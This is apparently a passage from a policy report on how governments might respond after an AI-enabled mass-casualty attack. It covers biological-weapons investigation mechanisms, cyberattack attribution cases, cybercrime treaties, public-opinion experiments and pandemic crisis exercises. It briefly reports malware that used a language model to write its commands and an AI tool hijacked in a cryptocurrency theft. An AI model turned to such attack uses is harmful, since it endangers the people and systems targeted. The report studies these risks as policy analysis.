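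An attack would differ from these epidemics in ways that could make states cooperate more or less. Governments would have terrorists to condemn, so the first statement should come faster than it did in 2020. The terrorists may also strike again, which makes warnings and shared intelligence more urgent. But much of the evidence after an attack is secret or needed for a trial, whereas doctors can usually publish what they learn about a disease. Accusations would also be more serious. Those of carelessness and concealment against China damaged the discussion for years, and a state accused of murder would have more reason to refuse every request for help.

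Two epidemics are also a very small sample. Ebola mostly stayed in three poor countries, where outside powers could help at little risk to themselves, while COVID-19 hit nearly every country at about the same time and made governments compete for the same supplies. These differences, rather than blame, may explain some of the gap between 41 and 153 days.

### Who could investigate

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The closest substitute is the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which the General Assembly requested in 1987. Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate a suspected use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, and no Security Council vote is needed. The Secretary-General then assembles a team from experts and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance.

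The mechanism has no standing inspectors, and a team still needs permission to enter a country. Nobody has yet used it to investigate a suspected biological attack. Its best-known mission was to Syria in 2013. Inspectors were already in Damascus when rockets carrying sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta that August, and within four weeks they had confirmed the use of sarin. Their mandate did not let them say who had fired the rockets. The mechanism might do well at establishing that an outbreak was deliberate, at least if the attacked country invited the team, but it would be much less useful for determining whether a suspected state was responsible if that state kept its laboratories closed.

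Russia and the United States once agreed to create a body that could assign blame for chemical attacks in Syria. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously set up a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty banning chemical weapons. The investigation found that Syrian government forces had used chlorine and that the Islamic State had used mustard agent. In October 2017 it also held the government responsible for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

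Russia, the Syrian government's main ally, called the investigation biased and unprofessional. It vetoed an extension two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out and vetoed two more that November, which ended the investigation. China abstained each time. Russia had accepted the same body's findings against the Islamic State and objected much more strongly when the findings concerned its ally. It could still have had honest doubts about the methods, since the investigators had not visited the site of the attack.

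Investigations of chemical attacks were able to continue because the OPCW's members can decide by vote. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to give the organisation the power to name those responsible. The chemical treaty also covers toxins, so the OPCW could investigate an attack with a toxin such as ricin, but not one with a virus or a living bacterium. The biological treaty has no organisation whose members could hold a similar vote.

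The Biological Weapons Convention gives states the right to complain to the UN Security Council, which Russia tested in 2022. Weeks after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia alleged that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The UN's disarmament chief told the Council that the UN knew of no such programme. Since 2005, the United States had funded work to make these laboratories safer and their samples harder to steal. It had earlier funded security in Russia under the same policy of helping countries with weak safeguards.

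Russia called a special meeting of the treaty's members, which ended in September without agreement. It then became the first country to use the treaty's procedure for complaining to the Security Council, and proposed a commission of all 15 Council members. On 2 November, the proposal fell seven votes short, with Russia and China in favour, the United States, Britain and France against, and the other ten members abstaining.

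Few of the ten governments that abstained seem to have found Russia's evidence convincing, but they didn't want to vote against Russia either. An attacked country that brought a sound complaint against a great power could easily face the same reluctance, followed by a veto. The episode also gave governments a reason to be wary of accepting foreign help with their laboratories, since a third country may later describe the help as a weapons programme.

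### How an outbreak could stay disputed

An outbreak may have begun naturally, through a laboratory accident or on purpose, and the first explanation has often been wrong.

| Outbreak | Early explanation | What came out later | How long it took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax in Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979, at least 66 deaths | Tainted meat, according to Soviet officials | A leak from a military laboratory, as President Boris Yeltsin admitted | 13 years |
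| Salmonella in Oregon, United States, 1984, 751 people ill | Careless restaurant workers | Poisoning by members of a religious commune | About a year |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Animals at a Wuhan market | Still disputed | Unresolved in late 2026 |

The Soviet government lied about the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and American officials were right to suspect a leak from a weapons facility. Nobody lied to the health officials who first investigated the 1984 salmonella outbreak in Oregon, but they had no reason to suspect an attack. They learned of it only after the leader of the commune responsible publicly accused some of his own followers. Moscow also spread a false story in the 1980s that American army scientists had created AIDS, and many people abroad believed it. Governments can therefore cite real precedents both for suspecting a cover-up and for dismissing an accusation as propaganda.

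COVID-19 shows that disputes over an outbreak's origin can last despite enormous scientific effort. American intelligence agencies agreed in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, but they have split over whether it came from an animal or a laboratory, and most of their judgments on that question are held with low confidence. A WHO advisory group said in 2025 that the available evidence leaned towards an animal origin, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the records it needed.

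Honest governments could stay divided in the same way. Suppose a new disease appears near a laboratory that studies similar viruses. Government A initially puts the probability of a natural origin at 60%, an accident at 30% and an attack at 10%. Government B starts with 85%, 5% and 10%. Both think an outbreak so close to the laboratory is four times as likely if the cause was an accident as if it was natural or an attack.

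A's weights become 60, 120 and 10, so it now puts the probability of an accident at about 63%. B's become 85, 20 and 10, so it still favors a natural origin, at about 74%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence but reached different conclusions. The location doesn't help either of them choose between an attack and a natural origin, because both explanations fit it equally well.

Better evidence would be a confession, an arrested accomplice or an AI company's record of someone asking for help with the agent used. With such a record, investigators might establish in days what took them a year in Oregon, unless rival governments disputed who could inspect the company's servers.

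States can provide medical help and condemn an attack in general terms before its source is known. But members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise to assist a country endangered by a breach of the treaty only if the UN Security Council decides that this has happened. A permanent member could veto that decision, and an attack by private individuals might not count as a breach. States could still send help voluntarily, as they did for Ebola.

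### Talks on the Biological Weapons Convention in late 2026

The treaty's members have spent four years trying to close some of these gaps. A working group set up in December 2022 is due to send recommendations to the next review conference in 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists the group's seven subjects, which include compliance and verification, national laws, and help for countries that suffer an attack.

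At the session in August 2026, delegates made progress on plans for a body that would track scientific developments, including how often it would report. They still disagreed strongly about transfers of materials and technology. Some countries wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, and others wanted to keep their right to refuse exports that might contribute to weapons. The same disagreement has slowed work on Resolution 1540.

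The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days left to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that delegates were discussing a scientific body, a mechanism for international cooperation and a "path towards" stronger verification. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to reach consensus that week. He reminded them that the treaty still has no permanent scientific body, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Because the group works by consensus, any member can hold up the whole report.

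In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The United States had ended the last verification talks, so the offer was surprising and briefly looked as though it might change the terms of the debate. But Trump introduced it by blaming the pandemic on reckless experiments overseas, which was unlikely to win China's support.

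The proposal seems to have made little progress in Geneva. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's account of the August session does not mention it, and neither do the two reports on the opening of the December session. American officials may be developing it elsewhere, but there is no sign of a text for other countries to negotiate.

AI-assisted verification would face technical and political obstacles as well as diplomatic neglect. Software might look for suspicious patterns in trade records, scientific papers or satellite images, but inspectors would still have to visit sites because the same equipment can serve a vaccine factory or a weapons programme. An essay co-written by Diane DiEuliis, a biosecurity expert, for the US National Defense University says that AI could improve detection and verification, but that states could also manipulate such systems to hide activity and distort data. Each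 government would want to know who had trained the system and on what data. After an attack, few people in Beijing or Washington would be persuaded by a finding from the other country's model, such as an American model's finding that China was to blame.

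## How states reacted to earlier cyberattacks

Cyberattacks by criminals have closed hospitals, factories and a major pipeline, but no publicly known cyberattack by a non-state group has caused mass casualties. Few deaths have been linked to such attacks, and most of those links are disputed. In September 2020, ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) forced the university hospital in Düsseldorf to turn away emergency patients. A woman died after her ambulance went to another city, but German prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway. In 2025 a London hospital trust acknowledged that a long wait for a blood test result, after an attack on its laboratory supplier, had contributed to a patient's death. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients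 from 2016 to 2021, but their estimate is statistical and cannot identify individual victims.

Earlier cyberattacks show how governments react to disruption and theft. Hundreds of deaths would put leaders under much more pressure both to cooperate and to retaliate, and past cases give little idea which pressure would be stronger.

### Colonial Pipeline and the arrests in Russia

On 7 May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days, drivers hoarded petrol, and Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The FBI publicly named DarkSide three days after the attack. President Joe Biden said the criminals were living in Russia and that Moscow had some responsibility to deal with them. He also said he did not believe the Russian government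 was involved, which let Vladimir Putin help without admitting guilt.

American and Russian officials began informal talks before their presidents met in Geneva in June 2021, according to *Chapter 8. Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) by PIR Center, a Russian research institute. In Geneva, Biden asked Putin to act against ransomware gangs and gave him a list of 16 sectors, such as energy and water, that he said should be off limits to attack. Putin replied that Russia had answered American requests about cyber incidents while the United States ignored Russia's. They agreed to start expert talks, led by Oleg Khramov of Russia's Security Council and Anne Neuberger of the US National Security Council.

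The United States kept pressing Russia while the experts talked. In July another gang, REvil, attacked the software company Kaseya and, through it, up to 1,500 businesses. Biden told Putin that the United States would act itself if Russia did not, and in November the US government offered up to $10 million for information on DarkSide's leaders.

By September the United States and Russia had resumed cooperation under a 1999 treaty on legal assistance, which PIR Center describes as basically frozen for years, and Russian investigators began to receive American evidence. The two governments had promoted rival UN resolutions on cyber security for years, but in October they proposed one jointly. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote.

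On 14 January 2022 the FSB arrested 14 suspected members of REvil, saying it had acted on an American request. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), an official said that one of the men was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline, and credited Biden's diplomacy for the arrests. According to Security Affairs' *One of the REvil members arrested by FSB*, the man had belonged to DarkSide, the gang behind the Colonial Pipeline attack, but also took part in REvil's operations.

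Russia was massing troops around Ukraine when it made the arrests. Nextgov's *Biden Official Credits Diplomacy With Russia for Arrest of Colonial Pipeline Hacker* (2022) reports that some observers thought Russia could have acted months earlier and was using the arrests as a distraction. The American official said that Washington saw no connection with Ukraine, but did not claim to know the Kremlin's motives. The observers may well be right about the timing, but Russia would have had less evidence to act on without the talks with Washington.

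The channel closed soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February. Khramov told TASS that the White House had withdrawn from the talks, and later dated the withdrawal to March. CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a dead end, Russian media reports* says an American spokesperson confirmed that the group had not met since the war began. It also quotes a Russian lawyer who suggested that the former defendants' "unique experience" would help Russia's special services against Ukrainian hackers.

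Russian courts eventually convicted at least eight of the men. The Record's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison* reports terms of between four and a half and six years for four of them. CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members* reports that four others received five years in June 2025 but went free because they had already spent long enough in custody. The American official had not named the man behind the Colonial attack, so outsiders can't tell what happened to him.

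Russia's arrests are the best evidence that a rival state will act against criminals on its own territory. But they took eight months of talks and threats, the United States had avoided accusing the Russian state, and Russia gave up little by making them. PIR Center calls this cooperation an aberration. A similar effort in 2013 produced one meeting before the crisis over Ukraine ended it, and another in 2017 lasted a few days.

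Police cooperation has since revived in a limited form. *EXCLUSIVE-Under Patel, FBI forges unprecedented law enforcement ties with China, Russia* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, says that FBI and Chinese officers have carried out joint raids and arrests. The new partnerships with both countries cover drug trafficking, online fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, acknowledged that the countries remain adversaries on many issues, according to *美FBI局长称已与中俄建立前所未有执法合作关系* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. These crimes embarrass neither government much, so the partnerships are weaker evidence of what would happen if the suspects had connections in a security service.

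The United States still relies on catching Russian cybercrime suspects abroad. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026) describes three such cases. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, so other countries must have handed them over.

### When governments blamed a state

Two attacks in 2017 did far more damage worldwide than the one on Colonial Pipeline. WannaCry, which began on 12 May, spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts. Researchers at Imperial College London found no rise in deaths at the affected hospitals. NotPetya, which began on 27 June, looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. It started in Ukraine and spread to companies including the Danish shipping firm Maersk and Russia's state oil company, Rosneft. The White House estimated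 that NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage.

The table compares the public accusations in these cases with those after the Colonial Pipeline attack and the October 2026 theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange.

| Attack | Who got the blame | Time to formal accusation | Who made it | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korea | About 7 months | The United States, with Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada and New Zealand | American charges and sanctions against a programmer in 2018, and EU sanctions on a North Korean company in 2020 |
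| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia's military | Over 7 months | Britain, then the United States, Denmark and others | American sanctions in 2018, EU sanctions in 2020, and American charges against six Russian officers in 2020 |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | DarkSide, a criminal group | 3 days | The United States | Recovery of part of the ransom, rewards for information, and the arrests in Russia |
| Binance, 2026 | North Korea | About 2 days | The United States | A request that companies block the stolen funds |

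WannaCry could have given rival states a common enemy, because it hit them at the same time. Russia was among the countries with the most infected computers. But the attackers had used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, and Putin called American intelligence the source of the problem. He was right about where the tool came from, although that did not make the United States responsible for the attack. If terrorists used a leaked American AI model, Russia and China would have an obvious precedent for blaming the US government.

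The countries that joined the accusations were nearly all American allies, and neither Russia nor China accepted them. The penalties came late and fell mostly on people beyond the reach of Western courts. Later accusations came somewhat faster. In May 2022, the United States joined allies in blaming Russia for attacks that had begun in January (U.S. State Department, *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine*, 2022). Russia still dismissed such claims as "unfounded accusations" in a June 2022 statement to the OSCE, a European security organisation to which both countries belong, and complained of attacks on its own systems from the United States, Ukraine and EU countries.

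### Criminals, proxies and state services

Biden could treat the DarkSide attack as a police matter because he did not think the Russian state had directed it. State and criminal hacking are often much harder to separate. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with hiring and protecting criminals who had broken into Yahoo. One of the criminals also searched the stolen email accounts for gift cards and credit card numbers for his own profit. The officers worked for the FSB unit that served as the FBI's contact in Moscow on cybercrime, so an American request for help might have gone to the people protecting the suspect.

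The Atlantic Council's *Take the bribe but watch your back* (2024) argues that the Kremlin runs something like a protection racket for cybercriminals. On this view, when Russia jailed a security officer for taking bribes from them, it was protecting its control of the arrangement rather than trying to end it. This is an outside interpretation of a secretive system, but it fits Russia's mild treatment of REvil. If it is right, tolerance, bribery and state direction can leave similar evidence, although only direction would make an attack the state's own under the usual legal test.

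States also pose as private groups. In April 2015, a cyberattack took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air, and a group calling itself the CyberCaliphate claimed it in the name of the Islamic State. Investigators soon suspected Russian hackers, but the French government did not formally accuse Russia's military intelligence service until 2025. Nobody died, but if a similar attack had shut down hospitals, France could have faced demands to strike the Islamic State for something Russia had done. Today, people might wrongly suspect a state of carrying out a real jihadist attack.

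AI further complicates attribution by making an attacker's skill weaker evidence of state involvement. Suppose 80% of state operations and 5% of criminal ones used to show a certain level of skill. Seeing that skill multiplied the odds that the attacker was a state rather than a criminal group by 16. If AI lets 40% of criminal operations reach that level, the same evidence only doubles the odds. Investigators who keep using the old ratio will accuse states too often, and a state that wants to hide will more easily pass for a criminal group.

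Nobody knows how widely attackers use AI. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* warns that AI-enabled attacks could lead to mistaken accusations and unintended escalation. It cites an MIT finding that 80% of the ransomware attacks examined had used AI, but MIT withdrew that paper after security researchers criticised its evidence. A better example in the article is malware that used a language model to write its commands, which Ukraine's cyber defence team found in July 2025. The article links the malware to a group backed by the Russian state, so states are adopting these methods too. The World Economic Forum's *Tech giants call for collective cyber defence action, and other cybersecurity news* (2026) reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies jointly warned in September 2026 that attacks would become more widespread and sophisticated within months.

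### The Binance theft

Investigators can also identify attackers from evidence other than skill, and the Binance case shows how quickly they can do it. Hackers stole cryptocurrency from Binance on about 29 October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea on 31 October, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (2026). *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) puts the loss at more than $6.3 billion. It probably helped that the FBI already had a name for this North Korean campaign, TraderTraitor, and that anyone can follow cryptocurrency transfers on public ledgers. An outbreak, or an attack by a new group that wanted no money, would leave no such trail.

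AI's part in the theft is less clear. *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that Binance was investigating an engineer's compromised laptop. A November 2026 Futurism report on the company's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. But in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool belonged to Binance and that none of the other steps needed AI. In his view, the new element was that the victim had AI.

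The theft could still count as AI-enabled in the sense used here if the hijacked tool mattered to its success. Governments would probably argue about this after a deadlier attack, because the remedy depends on the answer. Controls on models look useful if the attackers brought their own model. If they took over a hospital's AI assistant, the obvious remedy is better security at hospitals, which needs no agreement with China or Russia. The FBI didn't have to settle the question before naming a culprit, so a dispute about AI need not delay attribution.

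### The ransomware coalition and the UN treaty

Two international arrangements would be available after a cyberattack by a private group, but the main rivals do not fully take part in either.

| | Counter Ransomware Initiative | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support in late 2026 | 76 countries and organisations | 96 signatories, but 3 of the 40 ratifications it needs |
| Legal force | None | Binding on its parties once in force |
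| United States | Founded it | Has not signed |
| Russia | Not a member | Proposed and signed it |
| China | Not a member | Signed it |

The International Counter Ransomware Initiative began in 2021, while Washington was also holding talks with Moscow. In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 5th International Counter Ransomware Initiative* (2025), Singapore's digital minister recalled that it had just over 30 founding members and called American leadership pivotal. Russia was not invited, partly because it had a separate channel with Washington. *Outcomes from the 2023 Counter Ransomware Initiative* (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, 2023) records that nearly all the member governments pledged that year not to pay ransoms. The pledge did not cover private companies such as Colonial.

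The Counter Ransomware Initiative has more than doubled in size but may be losing momentum. Its October 2026 summit in Singapore, unlike earlier ones, ended without a published joint statement (Pundyk, Kim and Pérez-Alonso, *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?*, 2026). Police work continues. *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026) added 20 developments from July to September to Virtual Routes' tracker of government measures against ransomware, including an operation against the KillSec gang.

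Unlike the coalition, the UN Convention could give the United States, Russia and China common rules for preserving and exchanging electronic evidence. It would also require its parties to make hacking a crime and keep a contact point open around the clock. But it lets a state refuse a request that it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security, and a state that sheltered the attackers would surely refuse.

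Human rights groups and technology companies fear that governments will use the UN Cybercrime Convention to demand data about dissidents. Russia, by contrast, finds the treaty too narrow. It wanted the text to cover extremism and subversion, and it plans to ratify the treaty with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026). States also still disagree about how the parties should hold their meetings. Talks on the rules failed in January 2026, mainly over the role of non-governmental groups, according to Anjum and Abdalla's *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (2026).

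In August 2026 Russia's UN ambassador told the Security Council that the UN Cybercrime Convention needed a protocol to keep terrorists from using new technologies, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ (*Постпред РФ при ООН призвал принять протокол к Конвенции по киберпреступности*, 2026). Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees a January 2027 meeting on such a protocol as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information. The Convention must have 60 parties before they can consider adopting a protocol, so a binding one is not close. But Russia would have a proposal ready after an AI-enabled attack, and the United States would have to negotiate on it or explain why it was rejecting a treaty against terrorists.

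## Surveys, crisis exercises and forecasts about imagined attacks

No past cyberattack or epidemic closely matches an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack, but researchers can study how people react to imagined ones. Some have shown the public fictional news reports and asked about retaliation. Others have asked former ministers and other senior figures to act out a simulated crisis. Experts have also estimated how likely such an attack is, which is easier to ask about than how governments would respond.

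### Whether the public would want to strike back

*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people react differently when terrorists use computers instead of bombs. In October 2018 the researchers recruited 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel and showed most of them a television news report about an attack on their country's railways. They presented the reports as real and revealed only at the end that the reports were fictional.

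Four groups of respondents each saw a different report of an attack, and a fifth saw none. The reports described either a cyberattack or a conventional one, in which the attackers either derailed a train, killing seven people, or stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Respondents then rated their support for cyber and missile strikes against the attackers from 1 (none) to 6 (complete). The table gives the average rating for each group.

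| What respondents saw | United States | Britain | Israel | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadly conventional attack | 3.21 | 2.80 | 4.23 | 3.42 |
| Deadly cyberattack | 3.24 | 2.55 | 3.98 | 3.26 |
| Conventional theft | 3.07 | 2.53 | 4.07 | 3.23 |
| Cyber theft | 2.95 | 2.40 | 3.64 | 3.02 |
| No report | 3.45 | 2.61 | 4.23 | 3.33 |

The researchers conclude that only lethal cyberterrorism produces strong support for retaliation. Deadly attacks did produce more support than thefts, but "strong" seems an overstatement, because every American and British group averaged below 3.5, the midpoint of the scale. People who saw no report were also about as willing to strike as those who saw one about a deadly attack. A follow-up survey of 737 people suggests that this group, given no details, had imagined an attack with many deaths.

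Willingness to strike varied more with nationality and politics than with the type of attack. After a deadly conventional attack, Israelis were on average 1.4 points more willing to strike than Britons, while the largest gap between two types of attack across all three countries was 0.4 points. People two steps further right on a seven-point political scale were about half a point more willing to strike. In the American sample, the differences between types of attack were small enough to be due to chance. The public reaction to an AI-enabled attack may therefore depend more on which country is attacked and what people there already thought about using force than on the use of AI.

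Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider report in Good Authority, a political science publication, that Americans' support for retaliatory airstrikes depended on the type of attack. In their experiment, nearly 1,100 Americans read about an attack on critical infrastructure. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42% supported airstrikes in response to a cyberattack, 55% in response to a conventional attack and 62% in response to a nuclear one.

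The two experiments conflict on American opinion, but they asked about very different numbers of deaths, and one used video while the other used text. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people could not yet picture a cyberattack as deadly as September 11, and note that deaths from a failed power grid would come days later and the culprit would be harder to identify. An engineered disease would also kill slowly and be hard to trace, but it might frighten people much more than a power cut, so their result is a poor guide to how people would react to a biological attack.

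### How anger and doubt affect the choice of target

The news reports made people angrier, and angrier people were more willing to strike. Shandler estimates that this anger added only about a tenth of a point to support for retaliation. But his article cites research showing that angry people may support aggression against groups that merely resemble the culprits. If the attackers were unknown, the public could direct some of its anger at a country it already disliked.

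Doubt about the culprit makes people more cautious. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a later experiment in which Shandler's team asked 2,025 people to compare possible responses. In one example, American intelligence was 70% certain that China was responsible for one attack and 40% certain that Britain was responsible for another. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but when intelligence was equally certain, respondents were more willing to retaliate against rivals than against allies. An American president with weak evidence against China would therefore face more pressure to act than one with equally weak evidence against Britain.

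Respondents in these experiments choose among punishments. They aren't asked whether they would accept a joint investigation with China or let their government share evidence with Russia. The results are therefore much more informative about public views on the use of force than on other responses. A public that supports airstrikes might also support working with a rival to find the attackers.

### Why public support is not government action

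Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, find that Americans support responding to a cyberattack in kind, though their answers also depend on how much harm the attack did and who launched it. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), which discusses this work, notes that political leaders decide how to respond, with public opinion in mind. *Responding to Uncertainty* cites research suggesting that public support can encourage governments to fight and opposition can restrain them.

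Leaders can also change what the public wants. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, reports that Americans' attitudes to using nuclear weapons can shift with the arguments they see in the press. After an attack, the government would supply many of those arguments and most of the evidence.

People may also approve of a strike they would not have chosen. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether Americans rejected nuclear weapons on principle by asking them about using nuclear or conventional weapons to destroy a terrorist weapons laboratory in Syria. Most of the answers depended on which weapon would work better. In one version, described in Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*, the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed but would kill 25,000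 Syrian civilians, compared with 100 in the conventional strike. About 39% still preferred the nuclear strike, and 52% said they would approve if they learned of it afterwards.

That gap of 13 percentage points suggests that a poll taken before a decision can understate how much freedom a leader has. The result is not a forecast that the United States would use nuclear weapons against a terrorist laboratory. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) discusses similar experiments in which many respondents also supported killing civilians with nuclear weapons in a hypothetical war with Iran, but it warns that smaller conflicts might not escalate in the same way.

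Governments may also respond less forcefully than much of the public would support. In 2020 hackers broke into American government agencies through software made by SolarWinds, and the United States blamed Russia. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports a poll of 2,500 Americans taken after the attack became public. Some 42% preferred a cyber or physical attack in response, 42% preferred sanctions, 9% wanted only a public denunciation and 6% opposed any response. In April 2021 the government announced sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats. The hack was espionage and killed nobody, so it is weak evidence about a mass-casualty attack, but it shows that a government can decide against force even when a large minority favours it.

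People asked to act as decision-makers in cyber crises have also tended to hold back. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a game in which those playing as China mostly preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. In a related survey of 800 people, 52% chose to calm the crisis, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose an offensive response.

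### How allies fell out in Atlantic Storm

After a smallpox attack, managing the vaccine supply would be more urgent for leaders than deciding whether to retaliate. In an exercise on 14 January 2005, current and former officials played North American and European leaders whose summit coincided with such an attack. They were most divided over vaccine, which was in short supply. *Smallpox exercise shows shortages of vaccine*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that Canada and Japan could vaccinate only about 20% of their people, and Turkey 1%.

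Turkey demanded immediate vaccine shipments from its NATO partners. Madeleine Albright, a former US secretary of state who was playing the American president, said the American public objected to sharing vaccine with countries that had not supported the war in Iraq. The grievance was realistic, since Turkey had refused to let American ground forces through in 2003, and a quarrel over one crisis can easily affect cooperation in the next, even between allies.

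The players also disagreed about whether to vaccinate everyone or only those at greatest risk, and whether the UN, the EU, NATO or another body should lead. *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* (2005) describes extraordinary pressure on leaders to keep vaccine for their own people. *Take-home lessons of Atlantic Storm*, which gives the organisers' early conclusions, adds that it was unclear how far treaties obliged countries to help an ally after a large biological attack.

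According to the Center for Health Security's *Atlantic Storm*, two American research centres designed the exercise with a network of North American and European health and security experts to examine how world leaders would manage a fast-moving epidemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative was one of its three funders. Groups that work on preparedness have some reason to write scenarios for which governments are unprepared. But governments did restrict exports of medical supplies in 2020, so this result has held up better than most.

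### Two exercises on AI and biology

Atlantic Storm included no rival powers, but two later exercises had Chinese participants or someone playing China. Both were held alongside the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of leaders and security experts, and in both scenarios terrorists used AI to engineer a virus.

| | Atlantic Storm, 2005 | FP Analytics and CEPI, 2024 | Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2025 |
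| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players | Current and former officials, as allied leaders | 24 senior figures, in pairs, as governments and other organisations | 14 experts and senior figures, with no government roles |
| What they had to decide | How to share vaccine and who should lead | How to contain the disease and prevent another attack | Which controls on AI tools for biology to recommend |
| Rivals represented | None | China, but not Russia | Two participants from Chinese organisations |
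| Main difficulty | Sharing vaccine | Supplies and distrust of vaccines | Whether to punish misuse |

FP Analytics' *Fighting ‘Smart’ Pandemics* (2024) describes the first of these two exercises. FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, ran it with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. In the opening stage, the disease killed a fifth of those infected, and some scientists suspected genetic engineering. The teams playing India and Africa's public health agency worried about vaccines and respirators. The Chinese team complained that unfair distrust of China's vaccines during COVID-19 had made it harder to work with other countries.

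Priorities changed when an anarchist group claimed the attack and intelligence agencies established how it had made the virus. Several teams, including China's, now treated the virus as a weapon of mass destruction. The team playing the UN's disarmament office started an investigation under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, but noted that the attackers had obtained materials in several countries, which made attribution harder. The American and EU teams called for stricter laboratory security and a coordinated effort to prevent biological weapons development. Several players complained that uncooperative states could easily block the Biological Weapons Convention.

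The scenario made cooperation between the United States and China fairly easy, so this result is less encouraging than it looks. By the time the players learned who was responsible, the world had a working vaccine and the pandemic was slowing. The culprits were anarchists without government backing, so no team had much reason to accuse another country. The teams never had to decide whether to share scarce vaccine with a government they suspected of helping the attackers.

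Some of the conclusions also reflect what the organisers put into the game. The scenario included a fictional international "vaccine library" that used AI to speed up vaccine development, and the report recommends considering one. It also promotes CEPI's goal of developing vaccines within 100 days. Both may be good ideas, but the exercise is not independent evidence for them.

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes a Nuclear Threat Initiative exercise in which an extremist group posing as a biotechnology company starts a pandemic that kills 60 million people. Participants included executives from a DNA synthesis company, a German military scientist and researchers from the Beijing-based Tsinghua University and Concordia AI. In the final stage, they acted as an international commission recommending how to prevent another such attack.

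None of the participants wanted to wait and see. They were most optimistic about managed access, which means checking who users are before letting them use the most powerful biological AI tools. They also supported rewarding companies and laboratories for good security. They disagreed sharply about punishments, which included prosecutions, sanctions and export controls against countries as well as people and organisations. Some thought these would deter misuse, others doubted that states could ever agree on how to enforce them, and a few thought they might work only within individual countries.

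The group also wanted an international forum on AI and biology, but had little interest in a formal new regime. They thought the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 were poorly suited to such fast-changing technology. However, they were giving advice and did not have to negotiate for a government. The Nuclear Threat Initiative had already set up such a forum, which its recommendations mention.

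### What experts have forecast

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, published a survey on AI-related biological risk that covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts had not expected AI to reach that level before 2030, but a model did so in 2025.

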